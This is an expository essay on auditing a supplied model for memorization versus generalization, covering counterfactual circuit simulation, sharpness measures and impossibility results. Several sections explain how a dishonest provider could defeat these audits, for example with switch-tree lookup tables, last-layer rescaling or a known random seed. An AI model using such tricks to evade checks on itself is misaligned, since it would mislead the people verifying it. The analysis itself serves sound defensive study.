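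Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it cannot be a table of its training data. Datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10 are too small for this limit to help Arthur.

Other tests check whether a model's completion depends on having seen one particular passage. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the passage and see whether it still gives the same completion. Arthur cannot do this because he does not know how Merlin trained M, and retraining takes a lot of compute even for those who can. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, retrained a small model 50 times to check 50 passages. They propose a test that takes less compute and needs only the model and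 its training data. It compares the probability of a completion after its original opening with the average probability of the same completion after other openings. For example, "John Doe" is a likely completion of "The murder was committed by", but because it is a common placeholder name, it would be fairly likely after many other openings too.

On the 50 passages, scores from the low-compute test had a correlation of 0.71 with those from retraining. Tiwari and colleagues then applied the low-compute test to the largest Llama and OPT models they studied, and found that 55% to 90% of the passages that earlier methods would have counted as memorized were just common phrasing.

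### Removing what a model has memorized

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove the memorized part of a model. They measured how sharply the model's errors increase, on average over the data, when its weights change in a given direction. The average increase is sharp for directions that many examples rely on and slight for directions that matter only for a few memorized examples, because each memorized example relies on its own directions. They removed the directions with slight increases from a few layers.

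They tested this on an image classifier that they had trained on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the images. Before the edit, the classifier returned the random label for 81.6% of those images, and afterwards for only 3.5%. After the edit, it gave the true label for 66.5% of them, although it had never seen the true labels for those images in training. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the memorized labels had lowered its accuracy somewhat, but it had generalized fairly well even with them.

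In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the edit reduced exact recitation of memorized passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts without a source text and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic either is partly memorized or depends on directions with few other uses. Facts such as the names of company chief executives have to be stored because no general rule predicts them, so removing what looks like memorization would make the model worse at tasks that depend on such facts.

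### What Arthur needs to know

Arthur needs to know how often M is right on new cases from D. Finding all of S stored inside M would not tell him this, because M may also contain a good general rule. *Deep lifts* (2026) constructs a network in which one part stores training examples with corrupted labels. This part defines an interval around each stored example along one coordinate of the input. It adds the correction that produces the corrupted label inside the interval and adds zero elsewhere. If the intervals are narrow enough, few new cases fall into them, and the network is almost as accurate as its general rule.

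However, finding a good rule can take a great deal of data. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for some distributions, networks that fit all their training data need a number of samples exponential in the number of input dimensions to generalize.

Arthur also can't trust a model just because it contains no stored examples. Suppose again that Merlin tries a million models, this time short rules with no predictive value, and that S records whether a company's shares rose or fell in each of 20 quarters. If each rule is right half the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets all 20 quarters right is about 61%. If one does, Merlin can deliver it as a single line of code that stores none of S, and it will be right about half the time in later quarters.

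## Looking inside the model: counterfactual simulation on logic circuits

With white-box access, Arthur can check how far M's correct answers on S depend on parts of M that respond to only a few examples. This is more specific than checking whether M contains stored examples. Chatterjee and Mishchenko based an intrinsic method on this idea, called counterfactual simulation (CFS).

### One format for every model

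The test works on logic circuits, in which each wire carries a 0 or a 1 and each gate computes one signal from others. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, a XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of them is, and an inverter swaps 0 and 1. Such a circuit can compute any function from bits to bits. A classifier for MNIST becomes a circuit with 6,272 input wires, eight for each pixel, and ten output wires, one for each digit. Merlin hands over the circuit and does not have to say whether he started from a neural network, a random forest or a lookup table.

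Chatterjee and Mishchenko translated their neural networks into circuits by rounding each weight to 8 bits and each value that passes between layers to 16 bits. The weights are fixed after training, so every multiplication is by a known constant and can be replaced by a few shifts, additions and subtractions. For example, 5u is 4u + u, and 11u is 16u − 4u − u. Multiplying by 4 or 16 only shifts the bits, which needs no gates. Even so, the circuits had 35 to 52 million AND and XOR gates, and the longest path from input to output passed through 5,500 to 6,000 of them.

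### Flipping the rare values

Arthur first runs every example in S through the circuit and counts how often each signal is 0 and how often it is 1. He picks a small number l and calls a value l-rare for a signal if the signal takes that value on at most l examples. Rare values are suspicious because a signal that is 1 for only one training image might belong to logic that recognises that image.

Counting these signals is not enough, because many have no effect on the answer. Suppose a signal is 1 only for the image x₀, and it feeds only an AND gate whose other input is 0 for x₀. The gate then outputs 0 for x₀ whatever the signal's value. Circuit designers call such a value an observability don't-care. A circuit could contain many such signals even if none of its correct answers depend on them.

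Arthur therefore runs S through the circuit again. This time, whenever a signal takes an l-rare value, he passes the opposite value to the gates that depend on it. The fraction of outputs that still match the labels is M's training accuracy under l-CFS, and the drop from ordinary training accuracy is the measure of overfitting. Don't-cares do not affect this measure, because flipping a value that has no effect leaves the output unchanged.

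In the second run, Arthur can replace a signal with a constant 0 if it is 1 on at most l examples, because flipping those 1s makes it 0 on every example. Likewise, he replaces signals that are almost always 1 with a constant 1. The work grows in proportion to the size of the circuit and the number of examples. A typical run on the MNIST circuits took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

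### The lookup table fails at l = 1

Merlin's lookup table for MNIST has a block of gates for each stored image. The block for image x₀ compares the input with x₀ bit by bit and produces a signal s₀, which is 1 if all 6,272 bits match. When s₀ is 1, a switch selects the stored label y₀. If the input matches no stored image, the circuit returns "0".

The training images are all different, so s₀ is 1 for x₀ and 0 for the other 59,999. The value 1 is therefore 1-rare for s₀. Under 1-CFS, Arthur passes on a 0 instead, so the circuit fails to recognise x₀ and returns "0". The same happens with all the other training images. The table's accuracy on S falls from 100% to about 10%, which is also its accuracy on new images.

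The disguises that worked against a black-box test do not work against counterfactual simulation. A table that stores 32-bit fingerprints and a table that recognises stored images at 120 different shifts both still need a signal that is 1 for only one training image. Flipping these signals leaves only the default answer.

For these tables, accuracy under 1-CFS happens to be a good estimate of accuracy on D, but Chatterjee and Mishchenko's experiments with neural networks showed that this does not hold in general.

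### Three networks with different amounts of overfitting

The test used three networks of the same design, each with three hidden layers of 256 units. One was trained on the true MNIST labels for only 2 passes over the data. The other two are the networks from the first section, one trained on the true labels for 100 passes and the other on shuffled labels. The table gives their accuracies before the test and the fall in training accuracy when l = 64, which is about 0.1% of the 60,000 images.

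| Network | Training images | New images | Fall at l = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 2 passes | 97% | 97% | 1.4 points |
| True labels, 100 passes | 99.90% | 98.24% | about 20 points |
| Shuffled labels, 300 passes | 91.27% | 9.73% | about 45 points |

The test ranks the networks correctly, with the one that has almost no generalization gap losing the least accuracy and the worthless one losing the most. It does this using only the circuit's tens of millions of gates, without any information about layers or weights. Results were much the same on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

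The sizes of the falls are harder to interpret. The second network's generalization gap is 1.66 points, and its accuracy falls by about 20 points. The third network's gap is over 81 points, and its accuracy falls by about 45 points. If Arthur subtracted the fall from the training accuracy to estimate accuracy on new images, he would get about 80% for the second network and about 46% for the third, but the true figures are 98% and 10%.

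CFS could also mislead Arthur about which model to prefer. It ranks models by how much they overfit, but he needs to know how often they will be right. The network trained for 100 passes overfits more than the one trained for 2, but is slightly better on new images.

There is also no obvious threshold for rejecting a model. Chatterjee and Mishchenko say the method has no settings to tune, because they plot the accuracy for every l from 1 to 1,024 and compare whole curves. All the curves end up at chance, since for large enough l even widely shared signals count as rare. Arthur has one model to accept or reject, so he has to choose both an l and the largest fall in accuracy he will tolerate. He could train a few networks of his own on S, with true and with shuffled labels, and see where M's curve lies among theirs. As explained below, this comparison is fair only if Merlin built his circuit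 in the same way.

### Evidence that the flips matter

Of the 60,000 images in the shuffled-label network's training data, 54,094 set no signal to a 1-rare value. A lookup table would have no such images. This network had slightly more of them than the network trained on true labels for 100 passes. Counting affected images would therefore have ranked the two networks in the wrong order, because only the flips measure how much the answers depend on the rare values.

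1-CFS can change the shuffled-label network's answers on only the remaining 5,906 images, so the network loses at most 9.8 points at l = 1, while the lookup table loses about 90. Chatterjee and Mishchenko conclude that ordinary training, even on random labels, does not lead to "brute force" memorization but finds patterns that several images share.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Sixteen signals that are each 1 for half of the images can form 65,536 combinations, enough to give each of the 60,000 images its own. A network could therefore identify every image it has seen without any signal being rare. The experiment rules out storage with one detector per image, as in the simple table, but not storage spread over many common signals.

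Another worry is that CFS might only measure how fragile a circuit is. If overfit networks broke down more easily under any disturbance, rarity would not explain the CFS results. As a control, Chatterjee and Mishchenko flipped signals at random, each with probability p, and compared the results with those of CFS.

Chatterjee and Mishchenko applied both CFS and random flips to eight networks trained on MNIST with half the labels randomized. A network that recognized digits perfectly but had memorized nothing else would match all the true labels and a tenth of the random ones, or about 55% in total. Under CFS, the curves of all eight networks passed through nearly the same point, close to 55%. Random flips did not produce this pattern. When a third of the labels were corrupted, the CFS curves met near two-thirds, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

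A falsely labelled image probably has few others like it, so the logic that produces its false label is used on few examples and CFS removes that logic early. The logic for recognising digits in general is used on thousands of examples and survives longer. The weight edit described in the previous section, which removed most of the false labels a classifier had memorised, had a similar effect. The result is encouraging for Arthur but hard to use, because nothing on a single network's curve marks the common point, and finding it requires several networks to compare.

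Chatterjee and Mishchenko also tried two other versions of the test. One flips rare values only some of the time. The other looks for rare combinations of the signals entering a gate, which is useful for gates with many inputs. Neither changed the results much.

### Random forests and the limits of comparison

Since every model is given as a circuit, CFS also works on random forests. It could distinguish Chatterjee and Mishchenko's good MNIST forest from the useless one trained on shuffled labels, although both were perfect on their training data.

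Comparing forests with networks was less successful. The forest trained on shuffled labels kept a higher accuracy under CFS than a network that had learned the true labels and generalized well. If Arthur had received one of these two models without knowing its type, he could not have relied on its score to judge whether it generalized.

This is a serious problem for any guarantee based on CFS. Suppose someone proved a theorem that any model that keeps accuracy a under l-CFS has accuracy of at least b on new cases. The theorem would have to hold for the shuffled-label forest, so b could be no higher than about 10% at that forest's score. The good network scored lower, so the theorem couldn't guarantee more than about 10% for it either. Chatterjee and Mishchenko themselves say that even if bounds based on CFS could be proved, they would not be tight enough in an adversarial setting.

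### One function, two circuits

The score depends on both the function and how Merlin wires the circuit that computes it. Chatterjee and Mishchenko's example is the three-bit function from the previous section, f(a, b, c) = a. Suppose S contains all eight inputs. The direct circuit is a wire from a to the output. The wire carries 1 on four inputs and 0 on the other four, so neither value is rare at l = 1 and the accuracy under 1-CFS is 100%.

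The redundant circuit has four detectors, one for each input that starts with a 1. The first outputs 1 only for 111, the next only for 110, and so on, and the circuit returns 1 if any detector does. Because each detector outputs 1 on exactly one input, 1-CFS replaces all four with 0. The circuit then returns 0 for every input, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Arthur would reject this circuit but not the other, even though both originally give the right answer on all eight possible inputs.

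The effect also appears in realistic circuits. When Chatterjee and Mishchenko rebuilt their networks with schoolbook multipliers, the networks computed the same function but their CFS curves changed. The curves changed again when they avoided XOR gates. In both cases, the curves of the more overfit networks still fell faster, provided that all three networks used the same construction.

A useful model could fail in this way even if nobody tried to make its circuit redundant. One example is the nearest-neighbour method, which did well on new images of digits. An obvious circuit for it has one signal per stored image, which is 1 if that image is the closest to the input. Each training image is its own closest match, so on S each of these signals is 1 exactly once. Under 1-CFS, no signal marks a closest image, so the circuit returns its default output.

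The same method can also be built as a circuit that should do much better. This circuit compares the stored images in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and passes on the distance and label of whichever is closer to the input. Each comparison goes one way for many training images and the other way for many others, so few of the circuit's signals are rare. However, Chatterjee's nearest-neighbour model for photographs, which generalized poorly, could be built the same way and would also do better.

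### A lookup table without rare signals

A dishonest Merlin can even give an arbitrary lookup table a structure in which nothing is rare. Chatterjee and Mishchenko show this with a balanced tree of switches, using parity as the example. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

With three bits again, let S contain all eight inputs, each labelled with its parity. A tree of switches stores the eight labels in a row. Each of the four bottom switches uses c to select one of two neighbouring labels. The two switches above them use b to select from those results, and the top switch uses a to make the final selection. Each input leads to its own stored label, so the tree is effectively a lookup table.

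But a switch at the bottom responds to every input, including those whose labels it does not hold. The first one holds the labels for 000 and 001, which are 0 and 1, so its output equals c. That output is 1 on four of the eight inputs, but it reaches the circuit's output only when a and b are both 0. All seven switches output 1 on exactly four inputs. The gates inside them are less evenly divided, but each takes both values at least twice, so at l = 1 there is nothing to flip and the accuracy stays at 100%. If Merlin had built parity from four detectors, as in the redundant circuit for f, the accuracy would have fallen to 50%.

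The stored labels don't have to follow any rule. In the earlier example with 20-bit inputs, the correct label is the first bit and S holds 1,000 examples. Merlin can split these examples roughly in half by one of the other bits, split each group by another, and continue until every example has its own leaf in the tree. He uses the first bit only if two examples differ in nothing else. The tree then labels every example in S correctly. But a new input gets the label of an example whose first bit is unrelated to its own, so the tree is right about half the time on new inputs.

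Because the labels are about half 0s and half 1s, almost every signal in this tree takes each value on dozens of the 1,000 examples. The largest l that Chatterjee and Mishchenko tried was 1.7% of their training set, which corresponds to 17 examples here. At that setting, CFS would flip almost nothing, and the useless tree would keep nearly all its accuracy.

Such a table needs relatively few gates. For MNIST, a tree with a place for each of the 60,000 images has 59,999 switches for each of the ten output wires. A switch takes three AND gates and some inverters, so the total is about 1.8 million gates, compared with at least 35 million for the networks. If no single bit of a pixel divides the images evenly enough, Merlin can combine several bits with XOR gates.

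A decision tree is a tree of switches, in which each test on a pixel decides which branch supplies the answer. This is probably why the forest trained on shuffled labels scored high. Nobody designed that forest to deceive CFS, but its tree structure hides much of what it has stored.

### Whose job is it to find a convincing circuit?

Chatterjee and Mishchenko reply to the first of these difficulties that Merlin is responsible for finding a convincing structure. A bad circuit for a good function therefore counts against Merlin, much as a muddled proof of a true theorem counts against its author.

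This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Arthur may reject good models. Completeness only requires that an honest Merlin can pass, and he can remove the redundancy from the circuit for f or turn his nearest-neighbour model into a tournament. Finding a good structure may take a lot of work, but Merlin has the resources.

The reply does not improve soundness. If Merlin may choose the wiring, Arthur learns from a passing circuit only that some circuit for this function passes. But every labelling of S can be extended to a function that has a passing circuit, namely a balanced tree of switches. A Merlin who knows the test can therefore always pass it, even with a bad model. The 2020 version of the paper accepts this, and its abstract calls the method "unsuitable in an adversarial setting".

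Arthur might be able to repair the test by looking for rare combinations of signals instead of rare single signals. In the tree for the 20-bit example, the control bits along one path together pick out one training example, although none of them is rare alone. Chatterjee and Mishchenko raise the idea of a global kind of rarity that would cover more of the circuit at once. But large combinations are rare in every model. The 784 pixels of a training image form a combination that no other image has, and a good network uses them all. Arthur would need to separate combinations that the model uses to recognise single examples from those that just happen to be unique, and Merlin would look for a circuit that makes the two hard to tell apart.

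Arthur might instead prevent Merlin from choosing the wiring. He could convert M's circuit to a standard form before testing it, but this is easy only for small circuits, and Moitra and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test of the code can detect every bad model. Or he could insist on receiving the weights of a neural network of a fixed design and compile them himself. Merlin would then have to hide his table in the weights. Chatterjee and Mishchenko tested only ordinarily trained networks, not networks trained to keep their signals common, so Arthur cannot infer from their results how hard it would be to hide the table this way.

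CFS is more useful when nobody is trying to beat it. An engineer checking his own work, like an honest Merlin, can use it to compare several networks that he has trained with the same design and compiled in the same way. He can see which of them depend most on logic that serves only a few examples, without setting any data aside.

### What later work took from the method

In 2020, Chatterjee and Mishchenko organised a contest in which ten teams tried to learn 100 functions from examples and deliver each one as a circuit of at most 5,000 AND gates. The functions ranged from parts of adders to telling two groups of MNIST digits apart. *Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Lau Neto and colleagues, 2020) reports that when a circuit was too large, the winning team repeatedly found the gate whose output was most nearly constant and replaced it with that constant, until the circuit fitted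 the limit. The basic operation is the same as in CFS, but the team counted values on random inputs instead of training examples, and used it to shrink circuits rather than to detect overfitting.

On the image tasks, this removed 3,000 to 5,000 gates from circuits made of small lookup tables like Chatterjee's, and accuracy on new cases dropped by at most 5%, so the rarely active logic contributed little to generalization. But the team was trimming circuits it had built itself and kept the smaller versions, so it didn't need to infer from the trimming whether the originals were any good.

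Chatterjee (2020) extends the findings about neural networks in *Coherent Gradients*. The gradient for a training example is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error on that example fastest. To reduce the error, training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the sum of the gradients over many examples. Chatterjee proposes that similar examples have similar gradients, so changes that help many examples add up, while changes that help only one get little reinforcement. If m gradients of equal length all agree, the squared length of their sum is m² times that of one gradient, but if they are unrelated it is only m times as large. For 100 examples, the squared length therefore differs by a factor of 100.

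This would explain why training finds common patterns when they exist and otherwise fits examples case by case. Chatterjee's list of observations that the hypothesis should account for includes the finding from the circuit experiments that training discovers common patterns under random labels. He compares this with decision trees, which grow larger on shuffled labels for the same reason.

To test the hypothesis, he changed the training procedure so that no small group of examples could have much influence. For each weight, in each batch of 100 examples, he cut the most extreme gradients back to the level of the less extreme ones. When he did this to at least the two highest and two lowest gradients, networks trained on partly false labels no longer fitted more of the labels than were correct. With a quarter of the labels shuffled, about 77.5% remain correct, and training accuracy did not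 rise above that. CFS disables logic that serves only a few examples after the model has been trained, whereas this procedure keeps most of that logic from forming. But only whoever trains the model can use the procedure, and Arthur cannot tell whether Merlin did.

The gradient hypothesis has influenced model certification more than CFS, the circuit test that preceded it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) cites Chatterjee's gradient paper, not CFS, for the link between poor generalization and examples whose gradients disagree. Its own test changes a network's weights in small steps and measures how the network's errors on the training data change.

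## Other evidence from the weights and the training data

Counterfactual simulation uses only the model and its training data. Researchers have proposed dozens of other quantities, most of them for neural networks, that Arthur could compute from the same material. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) calls them complexity measures and says the ideal one is lower when the generalization gap is smaller.

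### Margins, spectral norms and sharpness

A network that reads digits computes ten scores for each image and returns the digit with the highest score. Its margin on a training example (x, y) is the lead of the correct digit over the best of the others:

γ(x, y) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x).

A large margin means the model scored the correct digit well above the others. But Merlin can make every margin ten times as large, without changing any answer, by multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer by ten.

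Spectral measures correct for this. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a layer with weight matrix W is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. In its simplest form, the measure for a network with L layers is

‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ / γ.

Multiplying the last layer by ten no longer changes the ratio, because the numerator and the margin both grow tenfold. With common activation functions, the numerator limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes, so a low ratio guarantees that M gives the same answer everywhere within some distance of a training image. This would make shuffled labels hard to hide, since two similar images with different labels force the scores to change quickly. But if the labels in S are correct, Merlin only has to make M behave well close to the training images, and new images may lie much further away.

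Sharpness is about changes to the weights instead of the image. Let w stand for all the weights and L(w) for the training loss, a penalty that falls towards zero as the network gives more probability to the correct labels. The sharpness is the most the loss can rise when someone nudges the weights by a distance of at most ρ:

max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + u) − L(w).

The idea is that a fit that depends on the exact values of the weights is likely to be accidental, while a "flat" model, whose loss barely rises when the weights are nudged, is more robust. But this measure of sharpness also depends on how Merlin writes the network down. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) recounts a 2017 result that rescaling the weights can make sharpness arbitrarily large without changing the function. For example, if Merlin multiplies one layer by 100 and divides the next by 100,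 a nudge of a given size has a far larger effect in the layer with the smaller weights. Newer versions of the measure scale each nudge to the size of the weight.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a similar problem in one of the newer measures. The last layer has a row of weights for each class. Adding the same numbers to every row shifts all the scores equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the measure can grow without limit. Opazo fixes this by first subtracting the average row from every row, which gives the lowest value among these equivalent versions. Without this correction, the flaw mainly hurts an honest Merlin, who may deliver a good model in a form that makes it look worse, as with the redundant circuit in the previous section.

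Even a measure without this problem may be a poor guide to performance on new cases. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) cites a finding that some of the flattest possible models do not generalize. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, note that very sharp networks can also generalize. They propose a different measure of flatness, which captures the expected gap if the network is calibrated and certain other conditions hold. In a calibrated network, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Arthur cannot check M's calibration on new cases because he lacks their labels.

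### Comparisons across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers with different settings and checked how well over 40 measures predicted their generalization. Some sharpness measures did well. Many others were negatively correlated with generalization, according to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022). Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, then invited other researchers to propose measures that predict generalization accurately.

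In the same year, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* judged measures by their worst settings instead of their average performance. It tested whether a measure and the generalization gap move in the same direction when one training setting changes. In its worst settings, no existing measure did better than chance.

Zhang and Louis (2025) show in *Position* that a measure can easily change for reasons that have little to do with generalization. One example is the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. For networks trained on a small sample of clothing pictures, the path norm was about 100,000 with one common training method and about 0.1 with another, although error rates on new images were similar. Arthur doesn't know which method Merlin used, so he could not interpret either number. Another measure, thought to be among the most reliable,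 changed much less with the training method, but its values were nearly the same for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty.

A measure that works on ordinary test images may also fail on degraded ones. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) compared measures on corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. They found that the kind of test and the network design affected which measures were most useful.

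The networks in these comparisons differed in ordinary ways, such as size, learning rate or training method. Nobody had trained them to score well on the measures, as a dishonest Merlin would.

### Directional sharpness

Tan and colleagues designed directional sharpness for checking models whose training may have gone wrong, by accident or on purpose. They distinguish auditing, in which the verifier has the training data, from certification, in which the verifier does not. Arthur has S, so he is an auditor.

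To compute the score, Arthur draws a small random batch of training examples, typically 16, and finds the gradient of the loss on that batch. He multiplies the gradient's length by ρ to estimate how much the loss would rise if he moved the weights a distance ρ in the worst direction. Call this estimate s. He makes that move, computes the gradient again there, goes back, and uses the second gradient to take a very small step that lowers the loss. This is one step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that seeks flat regions. He then draws another batch and starts again from the slightly changed weights, for five or ten steps in all. The directional sharpness is

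the standard deviation, over the steps t, of log(s_t² / L_t + δ),

where L_t is the loss on batch t and δ is a tiny constant. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues mostly used a version of s that takes the size of each weight into account. A low score means that the sharpness stays steady as the weights move.

Small batches matter because gradients can cancel. Suppose two training examples have equal and opposite gradients. Their average is zero, so a measure based on the average gradient would call the model perfectly flat, although each example alone pulls hard on the weights. In general, let g be the gradient averaged over all the training data and G the average squared length of the gradients of single examples. For batches of B examples, where B is much smaller than the training set, the average squared length of the batch gradient is about

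‖g‖² + (G − ‖g‖²) / B.

If the gradients cancel almost completely, g is close to zero, but the gradient of a batch of 16 is still about a quarter as long as a typical single example's. Chatterjee associates this kind of disagreement between examples with fitting them case by case.

Tan and colleagues also prove that if a model is in a region that is stable under SAM, its sharpness stays bounded during the test. The theorem requires several assumptions about the loss near the model, and it does not establish how accurate a stable model is on new cases.

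The evidence for that is experimental. On a grid of 1,152 image classifiers, directional sharpness had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.70 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.58 for the best of the older sharpness measures. Ignoring ties, this means it ordered about 85% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 79% for the older measure. The fastest version took 0.21 seconds to compute, compared with 0.92 seconds for measuring accuracy on the test set and 210 seconds for the older measure.

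Further experiments paired a good model with a faulty one that looked equally accurate to the verifier. The table shows how many times higher the faulty model scored than the good one.

| Fault | Directional sharpness | Older sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% false labels in training | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Learned to rely on a coloured square added to the training images | 12 | 1.0 |
| Backdoor: a hidden trigger changes the answer | 16 | 1.7 |
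| Loses more accuracy when its weights are rounded to 4 bits | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% false labels, checked on only 100 test images | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Directional sharpness separated every pair more clearly than the older measure did. But Arthur has no good model to compare M with, so he would have to choose a threshold, which the experiments suggest would be hard. A network trained by the standard method scored 5.1 times as high as one trained with SAM, although both came from ordinary training on correct data. Making 10% of the labels false caused nearly the same difference. The score also does not indicate how serious a fault is. In additional tests, models trained with 2.5% and 7.5% false labels both scored about 12 times as high as clean ones. Tan and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on models of known quality for the same kind of task. As with counterfactual simulation, this works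 only if Merlin built M in a comparable way.

The faulty models also differ from the one Arthur fears most, Merlin's lookup table. The one that suffers from rounding is an ordinary network, trained by the standard method on correct data. The other four learned from altered data, while the verifier computed the scores on clean data. Arthur can detect whether a model has learned false labels for some of its training images just by running it on S and comparing its answers with the true labels, but this check would not expose the lookup table.

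### A provider who wants a low score

Tan and colleagues came closest to testing a provider like Merlin when they tried an attack that uses SAM-style nudges to plant a backdoor. The resulting model scored about 60 times as high as a clean one, so the test caught it easily. But that attacker used the nudges to make the backdoor survive retraining, whereas Merlin would try to lower the score. He could train his bad model with SAM, which lowered a good model's score about fivefold, or include the score in what he optimizes.

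Merlin can also exploit the formula in a simpler way. Suppose M labels all of S correctly, and Merlin again multiplies its last layer by ten. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 5, the lead becomes 50, and the loss on that example falls from about 0.007 to about 2 × 10⁻²². The gradient shrinks similarly. With a large enough multiplier, the ratio s_t² / L_t becomes negligible next to δ at every step, as long as the nudges don't make M misclassify any training examples. The logarithm then barely changes between steps, so the standard deviation is close to zero, the best possible score. Arthur could undo this by shrinking the last layer until the loss returns to a normal level, but he would have to anticipate every such trick.

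He should also choose his random batches only after receiving M. In the scheme Tan and colleagues describe, the random seed that determines the batches is public. If Merlin knew it in advance, he could tune M to do well on those batches.

Tan and colleagues don't claim to rule out such cheating. They point out that a provider's hidden aim may be statistically independent of the training data, in which case nobody could detect it from the model and those data alone.

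For verifiers who may not see the training data, Tan and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. Extrapolating from published figures for another system, they estimate that such a proof would take 24 minutes for a small network and 89 minutes for a larger one, VGG-11. Proving that the provider had carried out the whole training of VGG-11 correctly would take about 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. The proof assumes that the training data are authentic. It certifies that the score is below some threshold, but Tan and colleagues say that it does not prove the link between the score and generalization. Arthur wouldn't need this proof, since he has both M and S and can compute the score himself in under a second.

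### Why no formula can be tight in every case

Perhaps someone will find a better measure. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a limit on what any of them can do. They consider bounds of the form

error on new cases < error on S + C(M, S),

where C is any quantity computed from the model and its training data. A bound is tight if the two sides are close. A bound that always allows for 100% error is valid but useless.

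The 20-bit example from an earlier section illustrates the argument, with one change. Suppose a separate coin toss decides the correct label of each of the 1,048,576 inputs, and S reveals 1,000 of these labels. One Merlin knows all the labels and delivers a perfect model. Another knows only S and tosses his own coins for the rest, so his model is right on about half of the new inputs. In both cases, Arthur receives 1,000 labels and a model that agrees with them but whose other answers are random. Every combination of S and M is equally likely with either Merlin, so no formula based on S and M can be used to distinguish the two cases. An estimate of 75% for M's accuracy is off by about 25 percentage points in both cases, and changing it to reduce the error in one case increases the error in the other.

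The general theorem uses the VC dimension of a class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension d is large and S has at most d/2 examples, any estimate of M's error based on M, S and the class of models will be off by about 12.5 percentage points or more roughly half the time, for at least one of the two kinds of Merlin. This is true however much computing power is used.

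The theorem makes no assumption about how inputs and labels are related. Gastpar and colleagues point out that the inputs could even be ordinary MNIST images, as long as their labels could be anything. Real labels do depend on their inputs, so a measure could still be tight for the kinds of data people care about. They therefore suggest that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks should say which distributions or training methods it is meant for. They also acknowledge a debate about which published bounds the theorem covers, and think it covers those based on spectral norms and sharpness.

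Knowing how Merlin trained M would help Arthur only partly. Suppose the correct label is the parity of some unknown subset of the input bits, and the training method favours a small family of such subsets and finds one in that family that fits S. M is perfect if this subset is the correct one, but if the correct subset lies outside the family, M is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, because any two different parity functions disagree on half of them. When S is too small to distinguish these cases, Arthur can't determine M's accuracy even if he knows everything about the training method. Gastpar and colleagues prove more generally that if a method learns some patterns well in such a setting, no bound for that method can be tight for every distribution.

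Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, show that tight bounds do exist for training methods that are stable enough, meaning roughly that removing several examples from the training data changes the model's loss little. But stability is a property of the training method, and Arthur sees only the one model it produced.

### Proofs and estimates from the weights

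A network's accuracy can also be deduced from its weights, without relying on a correlation observed in other networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. They studied how the networks find the largest number and used this understanding to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. As ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains, the longest proof checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy, while the shortest shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, a better understanding of the network gives a shorter proof of the same bound.

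Gross and colleagues tested their method only on honestly trained networks, but a valid proof remains valid even if Merlin built the network to deceive, which makes it much stronger evidence than a low sharpness score. However, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as starting from a given distribution and bounding the accuracy over it. In the task of Gross and colleagues, the possible inputs are known, and anyone can tell which number is largest. In the original 20-bit example, Arthur could detect the lookup table by running it on all 1,048,576 inputs if he knew that the correct label is the first bit. Without that rule, he can prove things about M's answers but not that they are right. If he used S as the distribution, the proof would only confirm M's accuracy on S, which he can measure directly.

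The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, thinks proofs will not scale to large networks. A proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between all the parts of a network, so its bound gets looser as the network gets more complicated. ARC wants to replace proofs with estimates that assume the parts do not interact in any special way unless an explanation of the network shows they do.

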